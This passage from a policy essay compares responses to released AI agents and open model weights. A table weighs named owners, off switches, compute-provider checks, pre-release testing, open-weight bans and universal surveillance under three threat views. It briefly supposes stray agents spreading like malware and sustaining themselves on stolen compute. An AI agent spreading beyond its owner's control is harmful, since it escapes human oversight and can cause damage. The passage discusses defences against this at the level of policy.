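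This reply depends heavily on the probabilities. If the Panopticon cost $1.15 trillion a year and civilizational devastation would cost $500 trillion, the system would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of devastation by only 0.23 percentage points. But if it also raised the yearly chance of an equally bad, permanent tyranny by the same amount, the whole benefit would disappear. Nobody can estimate either change in probability that precisely.

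Uncertainty supports delaying the release of weights better than it supports building a Panopticon. A developer can end a delay if the danger turns out to be small, but can't recall weights after releasing them. The people who control a Panopticon may refuse to give it up even if the danger never appears.

### Measures that do not depend on one view

Several measures are worth taking whether released agents resemble easy nukes, ordinary malware or pollution, although the reasons differ.

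| Measure | Type-1 view | Malware view | Ordinary-release view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair software faster and secure neglected devices | Buys time, though one failure may be enough | Slows the spread of agents | Limits the damage from stray agents |
| Give every agent a named owner, activity records and an off switch | Does little against determined destroyers | Helps investigators trace agents | Makes owners responsible and reduces accidents |
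| Have compute providers check customers and report stolen use | Makes large populations harder to sustain | Shortens the time each copy survives | Identifies owners who have lost track of agents |
| Test models and give defenders access before publishing weights | Delays access to the most dangerous abilities | Keeps defenders ahead | Finds harmful tendencies before they spread |
| Permanently ban capable open weights | Could be justified if devastation is a realistic prospect | Takes useful tools from defenders | Leaves most agents in use |
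| Monitor everyone continuously | Could be justified in an extreme case | Far exceeds the danger | Looks for bad intentions that most owners do not have |

The first four have moderate costs and would be useful even if the easy-nukes comparison were wrong. Screening orders for synthetic DNA belongs in the same group because it protects against pathogens whether or not an AI helped design them.

Universal surveillance and a permanent ban on open weights are justified only if the Type-1 view is true, or at least likely enough to outweigh their drawbacks. The ban is more likely to meet that condition. It can be limited to models with a specific dangerous ability, such as giving a beginner reliable help with a pandemic pathogen, and developers can test for that ability before publication. Supporters of universal surveillance would also have to show that controls on weights, chips and cloud accounts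 had failed, and that watching people would stop the agents those controls missed.
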